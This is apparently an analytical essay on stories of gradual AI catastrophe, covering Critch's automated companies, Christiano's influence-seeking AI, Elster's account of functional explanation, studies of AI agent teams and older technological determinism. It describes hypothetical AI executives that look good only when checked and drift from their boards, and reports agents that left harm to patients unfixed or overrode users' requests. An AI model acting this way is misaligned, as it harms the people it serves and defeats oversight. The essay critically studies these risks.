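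But in every version, companies that don't automate fall behind and governments fail to stop the process. The companies' objectives also turn out to be bad for humanity, and the people who nominally run the companies can't change them.

A reader who reviewed Critch's post on the forum was worried about the first of these. The reviewer had everyone they mentored study the post, but thought that almost all the scenarios assumed that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. In practice, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. These obstacles may only cause delay, but a writer would then have to show that the delay is too short for people to do anything useful with it.

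Critch openly assumes that governments fail. He writes that it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". This assumption is most of his answer to how the errors go uncorrected, and varying the other details of the story doesn't show whether it is true. For example, two orders of automation, two responses by the banks and two speeds make eight different stories, but all eight would end differently if a government could shut the companies down in time.

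The version in which banks adapt does explain why governments might fail, because countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't. This mechanism is real, but it works only if countries can't agree on common rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries have sometimes reached such agreements even when relations were tense, and mention the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Neither treaty proves that governments would agree about automated companies, which bring their host countries far more money than ozone-destroying chemicals did. But a version in which the largest economies try to agree would be a much harder test of Critch's claim than one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers.

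Critch's own views suggest such a version, because he doesn't think all RAAPs are bad. He supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in regulation, in which competition would help regulators keep up with technology. If that worked, keeping companies under control would also be a robust process that didn't depend on who carried it out. The ending would then depend on which of the two processes was stronger, but none of Critch's versions shows them in conflict.

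The law is another detail that could change. In Critch's slow versions, courts judge harm by consumer welfare, so they can't act against the companies. American courts adopted this standard only in the late 1970s, and legislators could replace it. Gilbert's suggestion of new grounds for antitrust action amounts to a fifth version of the story, though he doesn't say how it would end.

Competition alone doesn't explain why the companies turn against people either. A company can automate everything and still do what its owners want, and owners running out of oxygen would presumably tell it to stop. The ending requires that the owners can't make it stop, and Christiano asked Critch in the comments why companies would fail their own shareholders. In every version, Critch attributes this failure partly to objectives that nobody understands. So the outcome depends on the software's objectives, even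 if it may not depend on which company makes the software.

Another difficulty is that Critch's variations on the story show only that a reader can imagine the same ending after a different beginning, not that the beginning leads to it. He made the engineering-first version by crossing out some words in the management-first one and adding others, and where governments fail to regulate the companies, he just noted that the details were the same. Critch suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the market forces seem realistic to them. That may be true, but Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters showed that the ease of imagining a story is poor evidence that it will happen.

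*What failure looks like* partly passes the test. Christiano's proxies go wrong in four kinds of institution, so Part I doesn't depend on the police in particular. Part II also doesn't depend on one training method. But repairs fail in all four kinds of institution, and Christiano never considers one where repairs work for longer, or asks whether that institution could help rescue the others.

The missing variation is easier to see in a shorter pair of stories about nuclear war in Critch's post. Two countries build AI systems to detect attacks. In one story, each system retaliates automatically. In the other, people monitor the systems and have public instructions to retaliate if they see an attack. In both stories, one system malfunctions and everyone dies. Critch attributes both endings to the same process, in which countries deter threats by making threats of their own.

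Something like the second story happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the outcome depended on which officer was on duty that night.

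## Functional explanation and the demand for a mechanism

In the Production Web, Critch's story about automated companies, nearly every company ends up automated because automated companies do better than the rest. Philosophers call this a functional explanation because it explains a practice by its effects. Biologists often use such explanations, for example when they say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make it easier to fly.

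These explanations seem to get causation backwards, since a bird has its bones before it flies, and an effect can't cause something that came before it. Darwin solved this puzzle for birds. Among their ancestors, those with lighter bones flew better and left more offspring, so the effect of light bones in one generation helped cause light bones in the next. In the early 1980s the philosophers Jon Elster and G. A. Cohen disagreed about whether social practices could be explained in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* places Elster's challenge within "analytical Marxism", a movement that tried to restate Marx's ideas rigorously. Their question arises for any story in which a catastrophe happens without anyone in particular bringing it about, including stories about AI.

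### Elster's conditions

In *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982), Elster accepted that institutions often have benefits that nobody planned or noticed, but he objected to treating such a benefit as the reason the institution exists. One of his examples was Marx's remark that the medieval Catholic Church strengthened its rule by recruiting the best minds in the land, regardless of their birth. Even if it did, bishops might have promoted clever peasants only because they needed people who could keep accounts, in which case the benefit wouldn't explain the promotions.

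Elster thought that the benefit a group gets from a practice explains the practice only if it meets five conditions:

1. The practice produces the benefit.
2. The benefit is good for the group.
3. The people who follow the practice don't intend the benefit.
4. The group doesn't realize that the practice produces it.
5. The benefit keeps the practice going, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

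Conditions 3 and 4 exclude practices that people adopt because they want the effects, since their intentions are enough to explain those practices. The feedback loop in condition 5 plays the same role for societies that reproduction plays for birds. Elster complained that people who offer functional explanations usually assume this loop instead of demonstrating it.

Managers in the Production Web buy automation software because they expect it to make money, so their purchases don't need a functional explanation. But nobody intends the companies to later stop answering to their owners. To explain this by competition, Critch needs a feedback loop in which weaker oversight makes a company grow faster, and faster growth leaves more of the economy under weak oversight. The competitive pressure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* clearly creates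 such a loop for automation, but it is less clear that it creates one for ignoring owners.

Part II of *What failure looks like* better meets the demand for a mechanism. Christiano explains influence-seeking policies partly by their effect, a high score in training, and training is the feedback loop that favors them. People can still doubt that influence-seeking policies would score highly.

### Cohen's reply

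Cohen thought people could know a functional explanation was true before they knew how it worked. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he relied on what he called consequence laws, under which a practice comes about if it would have a certain effect.

One of his examples was that shoe factories are large because large factories make shoes more cheaply. An observer who visited many industries and found large factories wherever size would cut costs, and small ones wherever it wouldn't, would have good evidence that the savings explain the size. She might not know whether the owners calculated the savings in advance or whether the small factories went bankrupt, but she could look into that later.

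Cohen defended this view in a letter to The New York Review of Books in February 1980, after Peter Singer had reviewed his book there. He pointed out that people had explained the features of animals by their usefulness before Darwin discovered the mechanism, and that the discovery "vindicated" those explanations. Marx might similarly have been right about history without being able to describe the mechanism. Singer answered that a Darwinian can explain giraffes' long necks by how differences in neck length affected the survival of earlier giraffes, without needing to mention the usefulness of long necks to the species. For Singer, then, the mechanism replaces the functional explanation instead of supporting it.

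Elster's main objection to consequence laws was that a third factor might produce both sides of the correlation. Suppose researchers found that companies whose boards rarely met grew faster wherever speed was valuable. Rare meetings might cause the growth. But young companies might both grow fast and hold few meetings, in which case making an old company's board meet less often wouldn't help it grow. Researchers who knew the mechanism could tell these cases apart.

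Even if Cohen was right, his defence does little to help Critch. Naturalists before Darwin had examined thousands of species, and Cohen's observer has visited many industries. But nobody has seen an economy of fully automated companies, so nobody can have found a law by observing one. Without a record of cases, only a mechanism could support Critch's explanation.

### Selection among companies

Elster thought functional explanation had no place in social science because "there is no sociological analogy to the theory of natural selection". A blog post on his paper, *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), objects that Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett had proposed such an analogy. In their account, ideas and habits called memes spread from person to person, some better than others.

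In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian had offered an analogy that suits companies better. Economists assumed that companies maximize profits, and critics replied that managers don't know enough about the future to do so. Alchian answered that it didn't matter how managers made their decisions. Companies that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck, and the others disappear. The survivors therefore behave much as if they had calculated correctly.

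He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, where only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be after a while, although none of them planned anything. If someone moves the stations to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even if no traveller changes route.

Selection of this kind requires three things. Companies must vary, because selection can't favour open companies over secretive ones if all are equally open. Their traits must persist. If a company grows fast because its board leaves it alone, and then appoints a more watchful board, its growth gives more resources to a closely watched company. And the traits must affect how fast companies grow.

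AI might make a company's traits persist better, because a company run by software can copy its software into every new branch, while habits in a human company change as people leave. But companies that all buy their management software from two or three suppliers may vary very little, and a fault in one supplier's product would spread as the product sold, whether or not the fault helped any company compete.

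The requirement about growth is the hardest for Critch to meet. Alchian's mechanism favours companies that make money, so serving its owners puts a company at a disadvantage only if doing so is expensive.

### What Christiano asked Critch

Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano raised this difficulty in the comments on Critch's post in 2021. Kosoy objected that the systems in Critch's stories were misaligned in the ordinary way, because the management software didn't serve its owners' goals. She also argued that people whose AI systems were aligned with them could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate with other people's systems.

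Critch asked Kosoy whether she was inferring from the bad ending that the systems were misaligned, or could point to a particular decision that showed it. Christiano replied that he had drawn the same conclusion as Kosoy, but that the story described so few concrete decisions that it was hard to say which were misaligned.

Christiano then asked what an AI chief executive aligned with its company's shareholders would decide to do as the company stopped benefiting people, and how the shareholders would lose the company's resources. He also asked why the AI wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong. If people were running out of food and oxygen, he would expect an aligned system to work as hard at securing food and oxygen as it did at building factories.

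Christiano was making the same kind of demand that Ngo had made of *What failure looks like*. But Christiano could say that the systems in his story turn against people because they seek influence, whereas Critch was trying to explain how systems that mostly do what their owners ask could lead to a similar outcome.

Critch answered with the most specific account of a bad decision in the discussion. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The board then finds that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all of them to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch called this a bargaining failure and suggested that competition law was part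 of the reason. By the time oxygen runs short, companies have become good at agreeing on simple goals such as production, but have failed to agree on complicated ones such as protecting human values.

This answers the question about who decides what, because the board decides to drop the check-ins, for a reason anyone can understand. It doesn't fully answer the question about correction, because the directors could presumably bring the check-ins back when they saw where things were heading.

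Christiano thought that the chief executive Critch had described was plainly misaligned. It kept the board happy with each decision while gradually departing from what the board wanted, and it behaved well only when someone could check. In his view, alignment research was meant to prevent exactly this. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He noted that 0.9999 is very close to 1 but 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero, so a small fault could matter a great deal over many decisions. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the faults.

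Another commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining check-ins that take different amounts of effort. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, a system that needs them is only slightly misaligned, and its owners skip them only because of competition. If each check-in takes much of the effort that training the system took, the system is already badly misaligned.

Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let the process finish. He pointed out that the United States, its allies and China produced a large part of the world's output, and that they had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. Their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them of what was coming. A handful of governments could then reach the agreement that thousands of company boards couldn't. Critch still put the chance of a race this century in which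 two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

Shah thought the story needed failures of both intent alignment and coordination. If people either solved intent alignment or became much better at coordinating, he did not find it very plausible.

### The missing number

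Much of this disagreement is about how much it would cost an automated company to look after people. Christiano thought the cost would be so small that the company would take an extremely long time to fall behind its competitors. Critch agreed that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but didn't think it would be tiny during the early period when several powers are racing to develop AI. Neither of them estimated how much faster a company would grow if it stopped answering to people.

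Suppose that companies without oversight hold 10% of all resources and companies with oversight hold 90%. For the shares to swap, the ratio between the two groups has to go from 1:9 to 9:1, which is an 81-fold change. If the companies without oversight grow by 50% a year and those with oversight grow by 5%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43, each year. The swap then takes log(81)/log(1.43), or about 12 years. If the difference in growth rates is smaller, it takes much longer.

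| Yearly growth without oversight | Yearly growth with oversight | Years to go from 10% to 90% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 5% | 94 |
| 5% | 4% | 460 |
| 5% | 4.95% | 9,200 |

Every row describes the same process, in which competition favours companies without oversight, whichever companies they are, and they end up with nearly everything. In the top row, the change would be well under way by the time a government that took five years to pass a law had passed it. In the bottom row, the process would take longer than all of recorded history, so people would have ample time to stop it. A story that leaves out the growth rates is compatible with both.

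The same calculation applies to Critch's check-ins. Suppose a company would grow by 50% a year if it never stopped, but stands still during each check-in. If check-ins take two days a year, rivals without them need about 2,000 years to go from 10% to 90%. If check-ins take half the year, the rivals need about 22 years. This part of the story therefore depends on how long a check-in takes, which is what the commenter asked.

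Critch could reply that a company may lose far more from a short delay than the time itself. A trader whose computer is a thousandth of a second slower than everyone else's may lose nearly every trade. If automated companies compete like this, a company that paused for two days could lose most of its contracts, and the top row would be closer to the truth. Companies might also copy a successful rival, which would spread its methods faster than the rival's growth alone. These are good reasons to expect a large number, but someone would have to show that they apply to most of the economy and not only to its fastest markets.

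Christiano estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and he reinvests 95%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the amount reinvested, his share would fall by only about a third, which helps his argument. He added that taxes usually move more than this from people who save a lot to people who save less.

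A group can also get richer while its share shrinks. In the top row of the table, the supervised companies end up with 10% of all resources, but they are about 80% richer than when they started. For people to run out of food or oxygen, the larger group must also be able to take or ruin what belongs to the smaller one. Christiano thought the most likely ways for competition to do this kind of harm were insecure property rights and war between blocs. If he is right, a writer can't explain the ending with growth rates alone and has to describe how property rights fail.

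Critch tried to explain why the advantage might be large. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency grows up inside one of them and makes it more productive, so the other has to copy it. The two subcultures share this simple goal, so they cooperate better with each other than their parent cultures do. Christiano asked how this would work for American and Chinese industries that make the same product. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would select against the cooperation that Critch's explanation requires.

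*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes another case in which the outcome depends on one number. Johnson examined groups of AI agents that compete for a limited resource, such as charging points for cars. More sophisticated agents sometimes made overloading worse and sometimes didn't, depending entirely on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. People can know this ratio before they release any of the agents.

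### Teams of AI agents

In 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that groups of individually well-behaved AI agents could act less safely than one agent working alone. Late that year, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). Their experiments identified some of the reasons and showed that a group can do worse than a single agent without any one member being responsible.

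In the main experiment, AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They couldn't achieve both, so they had to choose between safety and money. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of those and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient.

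Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that couldn't communicate with one another. All nine ran on the same Claude model as the single agent, so any difference came from how the researchers had organized the work. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

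Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another AI model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. Some noticed the harm but did not try to fix it because it lay outside their assigned part of the program.

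They then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. The gap fell to 18 points when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program. It fell to 17 when they added whether anyone had noticed the harm, and to 4 when they added whether anyone had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

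Such estimates can mislead if something else affects both the behaviours and the result, which is the problem Elster saw in consequence laws. But the researchers also changed how the teams worked. When they put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, testing and fixing recovered and the gap usually narrowed. The most reliable remedy was to do this and also have the manager write a safety specification. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help.

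The explanation worked less well in a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The sepsis results suggested that better models make worse teams, but this pattern did not hold in the news task.

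In these teams every agent worked for the same employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied something closer to Critch's worry, in which each agent works for a different person and all of them need the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, and compared a team of separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The teams did worse in all four settings, even when their members could send messages. These are the results for one of the models, Claude Opus 5:

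| What the agents shared | Team's result | Coordinator's result | What went wrong in the team | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | Many agents never acted, and nobody set priorities | A team leader |
| Machines for testing software before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Agents didn't put the most valuable work first | Telling every agent the order of priority |
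| A full clinic calendar, with facts about patients spread over several calls | 70% success | 85% | Agents booked urgent patients too late instead of moving routine ones | Stricter instructions about urgent patients |
| A group meal order or travel booking | Met one user's special request about half as often as the coordinator | About twice the team's rate | Agents confirmed the order before reading their messages | Blocking the order until they had read them |

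Calling all four "coordination failure" wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. A team leader helped agents share a computing budget, but in the group orders, letting only a leader confirm the order made almost no difference. Opus 5 teams that had failed before met the request in 47% of new attempts with a leader, and in 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. When the researchers instead blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%. The users' requests had nearly always been sent in time, but often hadn't reached the agent when it confirmed the order. This is a practical reason for Elster's demand for a mechanism, because people who know only that a group does badly can't choose between a leader and a rule about messages.

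Paliskara and colleagues give Critch some support, because agents that each served a different person produced worse results for the group. But not all the agents behaved well individually. In the group orders, at least one agent changed the order against another user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, and agents often made unsupported claims about people. The study doesn't show that this behavior caused the poor results, but the behavior makes it harder to say that every agent was aligned and that only the arrangement caused them.

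Both studies differ greatly from a whole economy. The largest team had 52 agents, and each run ended after a set task. Teams that did badly didn't grow at the expense of teams that did well, so the experiments contain no selection. No agent gained lasting power over anyone, and the researchers could appoint a leader or change the rules at any time. Paliskara and colleagues point out that people can't count on having a leader in systems that arise on their own, and automated companies in different countries would be such a system. A closer test of Critch's story would let teams reinvest their earnings over many rounds and measure whether teams that stopped checking with their users came to control most of the budget.

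## Earlier arguments that technology escapes human control

Long before anyone wrote about automated companies, people argued about whether ordinary machines and organizations escape human control. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its best-known defenders wrote in the mid-twentieth century about factories, electricity grids and government agencies. Critics complained that these accounts left out the owners and officials, and Ngo makes a similar complaint about *What failure looks like*.

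### Ellul and efficiency

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that efficiency had become the only thing guiding technical progress. His term "technique" covered machines and any method people adopt because it works best, including methods of running courts, planning an economy or persuading the public.

Ellul contrasted this with earlier times. The great swords of Swiss soldiers in the sixteenth century came in at least nine forms, because smiths followed their own habits and taste. As late as the 1880s, manufacturers put cast-iron flowers on sewing machines. They stopped because ornament wasted material and could throw a wheel out of balance. He thought people were giving up moral ideals in the same way. They still add talk of liberty and justice to technical decisions, but they drop it when it gets in the way.

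In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) quotes a passage in which Ellul calls the human being "a device for recording effects and results", who compares methods and takes the most efficient one. A machine could do the same. If efficiency settles everything, people have nothing left to choose. But somebody has to decide what counts as efficient. If one hospital treats more patients a day and another saves more lives per dollar, a health minister can't decide which to copy just by measuring more carefully. Ellul writes that people give up a good method when it turns out to be less efficient "from another point of view", which leaves open who picks the point of view.

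Ellul didn't think technique had always been out of control, because in earlier centuries it changed slowly enough for people to keep up. He traced its sudden growth in the nineteenth century to five conditions: centuries of accumulated experience, a growing population, an economy that was both stable and open to change, a society that had become easy to reshape, and a deliberate wish to improve techniques. He thought the fourth was possibly the most decisive. Religious taboos had lost their force, and so had the guilds and other close groups that used to resist novelty. This part of his argument is more useful than the part about efficiency, because it implies that strong enough groups can hold a technique back.

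### Winner and reverse adaptation

Winner tried to explain how people lose control of the organizations they set up. In a process he called reverse adaptation, they adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. In one of his examples, American colleges wanted to know how much applicants had learned, but the tests they relied on recorded only pencil marks that a computer could score. Many pupils spent most of their final year practising for these tests. Teachers then warned the testing organization that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests didn't require it.

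Winner thought large organizations had a strong reason to encourage this. An electricity company, for example, depends on its suppliers, its customers and the law. Because its equipment is expensive and takes years to build, an unexpected change in any of the three could ruin it, so it tries to control them. It tries to control the public's goals too, since those can also change unexpectedly. He described five ways organizations do this.

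| What the organization does | Winner's examples |
|---|---|
| Controls its markets | Manufacturers buy their suppliers, dictate prices to smaller firms or sign long contracts |
| Influences the politicians and regulators who are meant to control it | Railways, oil companies and public utilities |
| Looks for a new mission when the old one ends | NASA after the Moon landings |
| Creates the needs it serves | Advertising for consumer goods |
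| Finds a crisis that justifies its growth | Warnings from the US Department of Defense that the country has fallen behind an enemy |

An organization can combine these. Winner noted that power companies spent millions advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning the public about an energy crisis.

Winner's argument has the same form as Part I of Christiano's story, in which people adopt a measurable stand-in for what they want and end up working toward the stand-in instead. In Christiano's example, the public still wants to be safe while the police pursue the wrong goal, but Winner's schools adopt what the test measures as their own goal. That change makes errors harder to correct, because people who have changed their goals to match the results no longer see an error.

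Winner denied that anyone had written of technology as wholly separate from human wants. He compared society to a car that has a driver but doesn't respond as the driver expects. He also rejected Ellul's prediction that a powerful central state would eventually direct everything, arguing that many large organizations would resist being absorbed to protect their own positions.

He suggested checking the theory by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows his pattern and how much follows the ordinary one, in which people choose a goal and then find the means. But he wrote that doing this was not his purpose. Some of his own examples suggest that the check was worth making. NASA did look for new missions, but its share of the federal budget fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. He also listed the American supersonic airliner, which Congress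 had stopped funding in 1971. Both cases support his claim that organizations try to set their own goals. They also show elected politicians refusing to go along, and his theory doesn't predict when that will happen.

### Heilbroner's softer version

Ten years before Winner, the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a more modest determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner split this into two questions: whether technologies must come in a certain order, and whether each one brings a particular kind of society with it.

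He thought the order in which technologies develop was largely fixed, and gave three pieces of evidence. Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Technology advances in small steps, so nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. And scientists can often predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

Heilbroner also explained why inventions should come in a certain order. Engineers can't get far ahead of what people know, or of what other industries can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in ancient times, but it was a toy. A useful one needed large iron cylinders with well-fitted pistons, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton found hard to get even in the eighteenth century. He admitted that none of this was proof, and that in hindsight it is easy to mistake a sequence of inventions for a necessary one.

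Heilbroner's answer to the second question was weaker. A steam-mill does impose something on the people who use it, because they must come to one place and keep to a timetable, while craftsmen with simpler equipment could work at home and choose their own hours. But the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries and no capitalists. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Heilbroner also cited the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who complained that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters.

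Society also affects which inventions spread. French and then English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but got too little support from their governments and markets. The method succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there was no tradition of guilds.

Heilbroner thought technological determinism applied only to a certain period of history. Under capitalism, and under any socialism that aims mainly at more production, markets or planners reward each cheaper method, so new machines seem to arrive by themselves. He expected this to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. Unlike Ellul, he said what spreads new machines, roughly when it began, and what would stop it.

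### The people left out

The historian Leo Marx (2010) wrote in *Technology* that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen." He objected to statements that treat it as the cause of social change, such as the statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and set off the migration of Black farm workers to northern American cities. Because the machine is the subject of the sentence, the reader doesn't ask who bought it, who lost work, or who made the laws the workers lived under. He pointed out that most technologies are private property, and that their owners, company managers and government officials decide how to use them.

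His example supports his point more strongly than he showed. Black workers began moving north in large numbers around 1915, but farmers did not widely use mechanical pickers until after the Second World War. A historian who asked which landowners bought the machines, and when, would have noticed that the migration started first.

The word "technology" also makes it hard to say what is supposed to have caused what. Leo Marx asked what automotive technology includes. He thought it included the engine, and surely also the factories, engineers, shareholders and dealers. But he couldn't say where to stop, because roads, trucking companies, glass and rubber makers, and the oil industry are closely tied to cars too. If the term covers all of these, then "automotive technology changed society" means little more than that one large part of society changed the rest.

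A determinist can answer that it often doesn't matter who made the decision, because a landowner who refused to buy a picker would have lost money to a neighbour who bought one. This structural defence is again a good one if someone has checked that the neighbours were under the same pressure, but without that check it excuses the people who made the decision. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic side to determinism. A company can avoid having to argue for its product's merits by convincing the public that the product is inevitable.

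### The bicycle

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to argue that a technology's final form depends on people. In the 1870s, the standard bicycle had a very high front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups with an interest in it, including manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who hated bicycles. These groups disagreed about what the machine was for. The danger of falling off could be part of the appeal for an athletic young man, but it kept other people from riding. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretative flexibility".

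*The Social Construction*, a set of university notes from UMSL, summarizes the even less direct history of the air-filled tyre. John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. Opinion changed when the tyre proved faster, and it became standard by solving a problem its inventor hadn't been trying to solve. By about 1898 people took it for granted, along with the diamond-shaped frame, and the argument about what a bicycle should look like was over. Pinch and Bijker call this closure.

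This is strong evidence against the view that engineering alone determined the modern bicycle's design, but weaker evidence against determinism in general. Once cyclists cared about speed, races gave them a way to compare tyres, and the slower kind lost. People had chosen the standard, but the result was then fairly predictable. The study also provides little evidence about whether an industrial country could have gone without some kind of cheap personal transport.

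*The Social Construction of Technology* objects that Pinch and Bijker's approach neglects the social structure around the groups. A manufacturer and a woman whose family disapproves of her cycling both have opinions about bicycles, but the manufacturer has more power to change the design.

### Three meanings of determinism

Some of the disagreement came from people using the term "technological determinism" for several different claims. The political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three of them, which StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism* lists as normative, nomological and unintended-consequences accounts.

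On the normative account, technology is out of control when people judge everything by efficiency and stop applying political or ethical standards. City planners who care only about how many cars a road can carry are an example. Ellul's argument is mostly of this kind. It would be wrong about any city that turned down a faster road because the road would destroy a neighbourhood.

The nomological account holds that laws of nature determine how technology shapes society, regardless of people's attitudes. On this view, once people can build cars, a certain kind of society has to follow. Two societies with the same machines and very different institutions would be evidence against the account, which is why the Soviet Union troubled Heilbroner.

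The third account is only that technologies have effects nobody planned. People bought cars to get around and ended up with traffic jams. The account is obviously true, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost control, since a city that knows about the jams can charge drivers to enter the centre. It is therefore a mistake to infer the second account from the third. The same mistake is possible with AI. A harmful side effect of an AI system is evidence for the third account, but it doesn't show that people will become unable to do anything about such effects, which is how Christiano's story ends.

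### Hughes and momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes looked for a position between the determinists and their critics. In *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity supply, he treated the power station, the company, the banks and the factories as parts of one system, whose development depended on social pressures as well as on what the science allowed (Understanding Society, *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020).

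Thomas Hughes called his middle position technological momentum. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of a 1994 collection of essays on determinism, describes it as the inertia that complex technological systems develop. People can shape a new system fairly easily. As it grows, it becomes expensive to change because companies invest in equipment, workers learn skills that are useful nowhere else, and laws and customers adjust to it. Ellul gave a small example, a 28-metre machine that made one type of cylinder head for aircraft engines. It cost $100,000 and became useless as soon as the part's design changed.

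One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical company BASF. It had learned to make ammonia from gases at high pressure, and during the First World War it built very large plants to do so. After the war it didn't want to waste its engineers' expertise in high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for other products they could make in the same way. It began with methanol and went on to petrol made from coal. This petrol was too expensive to compete with ordinary petrol. In 1933 IG Farben, the group BASF had joined, signed an agreement in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price for it.

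Winner would have called this an organization looking for a new mission. Hughes's account is more convincing because he shows who made the decisions, which skills and equipment made those decisions attractive, and what might have stopped them. The project might well have ended if the government had not wanted its own fuel supply.

Momentum also implies that people who want to change a system should do it early, although that is when they know least about its effects. But momentum mostly explains why a system continues in the same direction. It doesn't explain why countries with very different histories so often adopt the same technologies.

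### Dafoe's mechanism

Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the article on structural risk discussed above, tried to explain this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thought "determinist" had become mainly a word that critics used to dismiss people, and that determinists and their opponents could both be right under different conditions, most importantly the scale at which they looked. A historian who follows one workshop for five years sees people arguing about designs, while one who compares dozens of countries over 500 years sees nearly all of them end up with guns and factories.

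He called his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It works by selection through competition between groups, especially states. People in these groups can organize themselves and use technology in many different ways, and they are free to reject an invention. But some arrangements make a group richer or better at war. Other groups have to copy those arrangements or lose territory, trade and influence to the groups that have them. Eventually, the groups with most of the power have similar technologies, even if many of their members would have preferred something else.

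This should hold only for features that affect wealth or military strength, so competition between states gives no reason to expect, for example, one kind of bicycle frame. It should also hold less well where competition is weak, or over periods too short for the losers to suffer the consequences.

Dafoe has used Japan as an example. From the 1630s, its rulers tightly restricted contact with foreigners. For more than two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened the country, and its rulers could ignore most of what was happening in European industry and warfare. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and the government gave way the next year. A new government took power in 1868. It abolished the feudal domains, built railways and conscripted commoners into a modern army. The samurai, the hereditary warrior class,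 lost their privileges. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

Japan fits the mechanism, since its rulers could refuse only until competition became strong. The case also gives an idea of the speed, since most of the change took about 20 years after more than 200 years of refusal. Particular people still made the decisions. Leaders from western Japan overthrew the old government and chose what to copy, and the samurai knew who had taken away their incomes.

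China was under similar pressure from about 1840 but reformed more slowly, and it lost wars and territory. This also fits the theory, which is a reason for some caution. If the theory is only that a country will either adapt or suffer for it, almost any history will fit. The theory needs a case that could count against it, such as a country that faced stronger rivals for a long time, refused their technology, and kept its power anyway.

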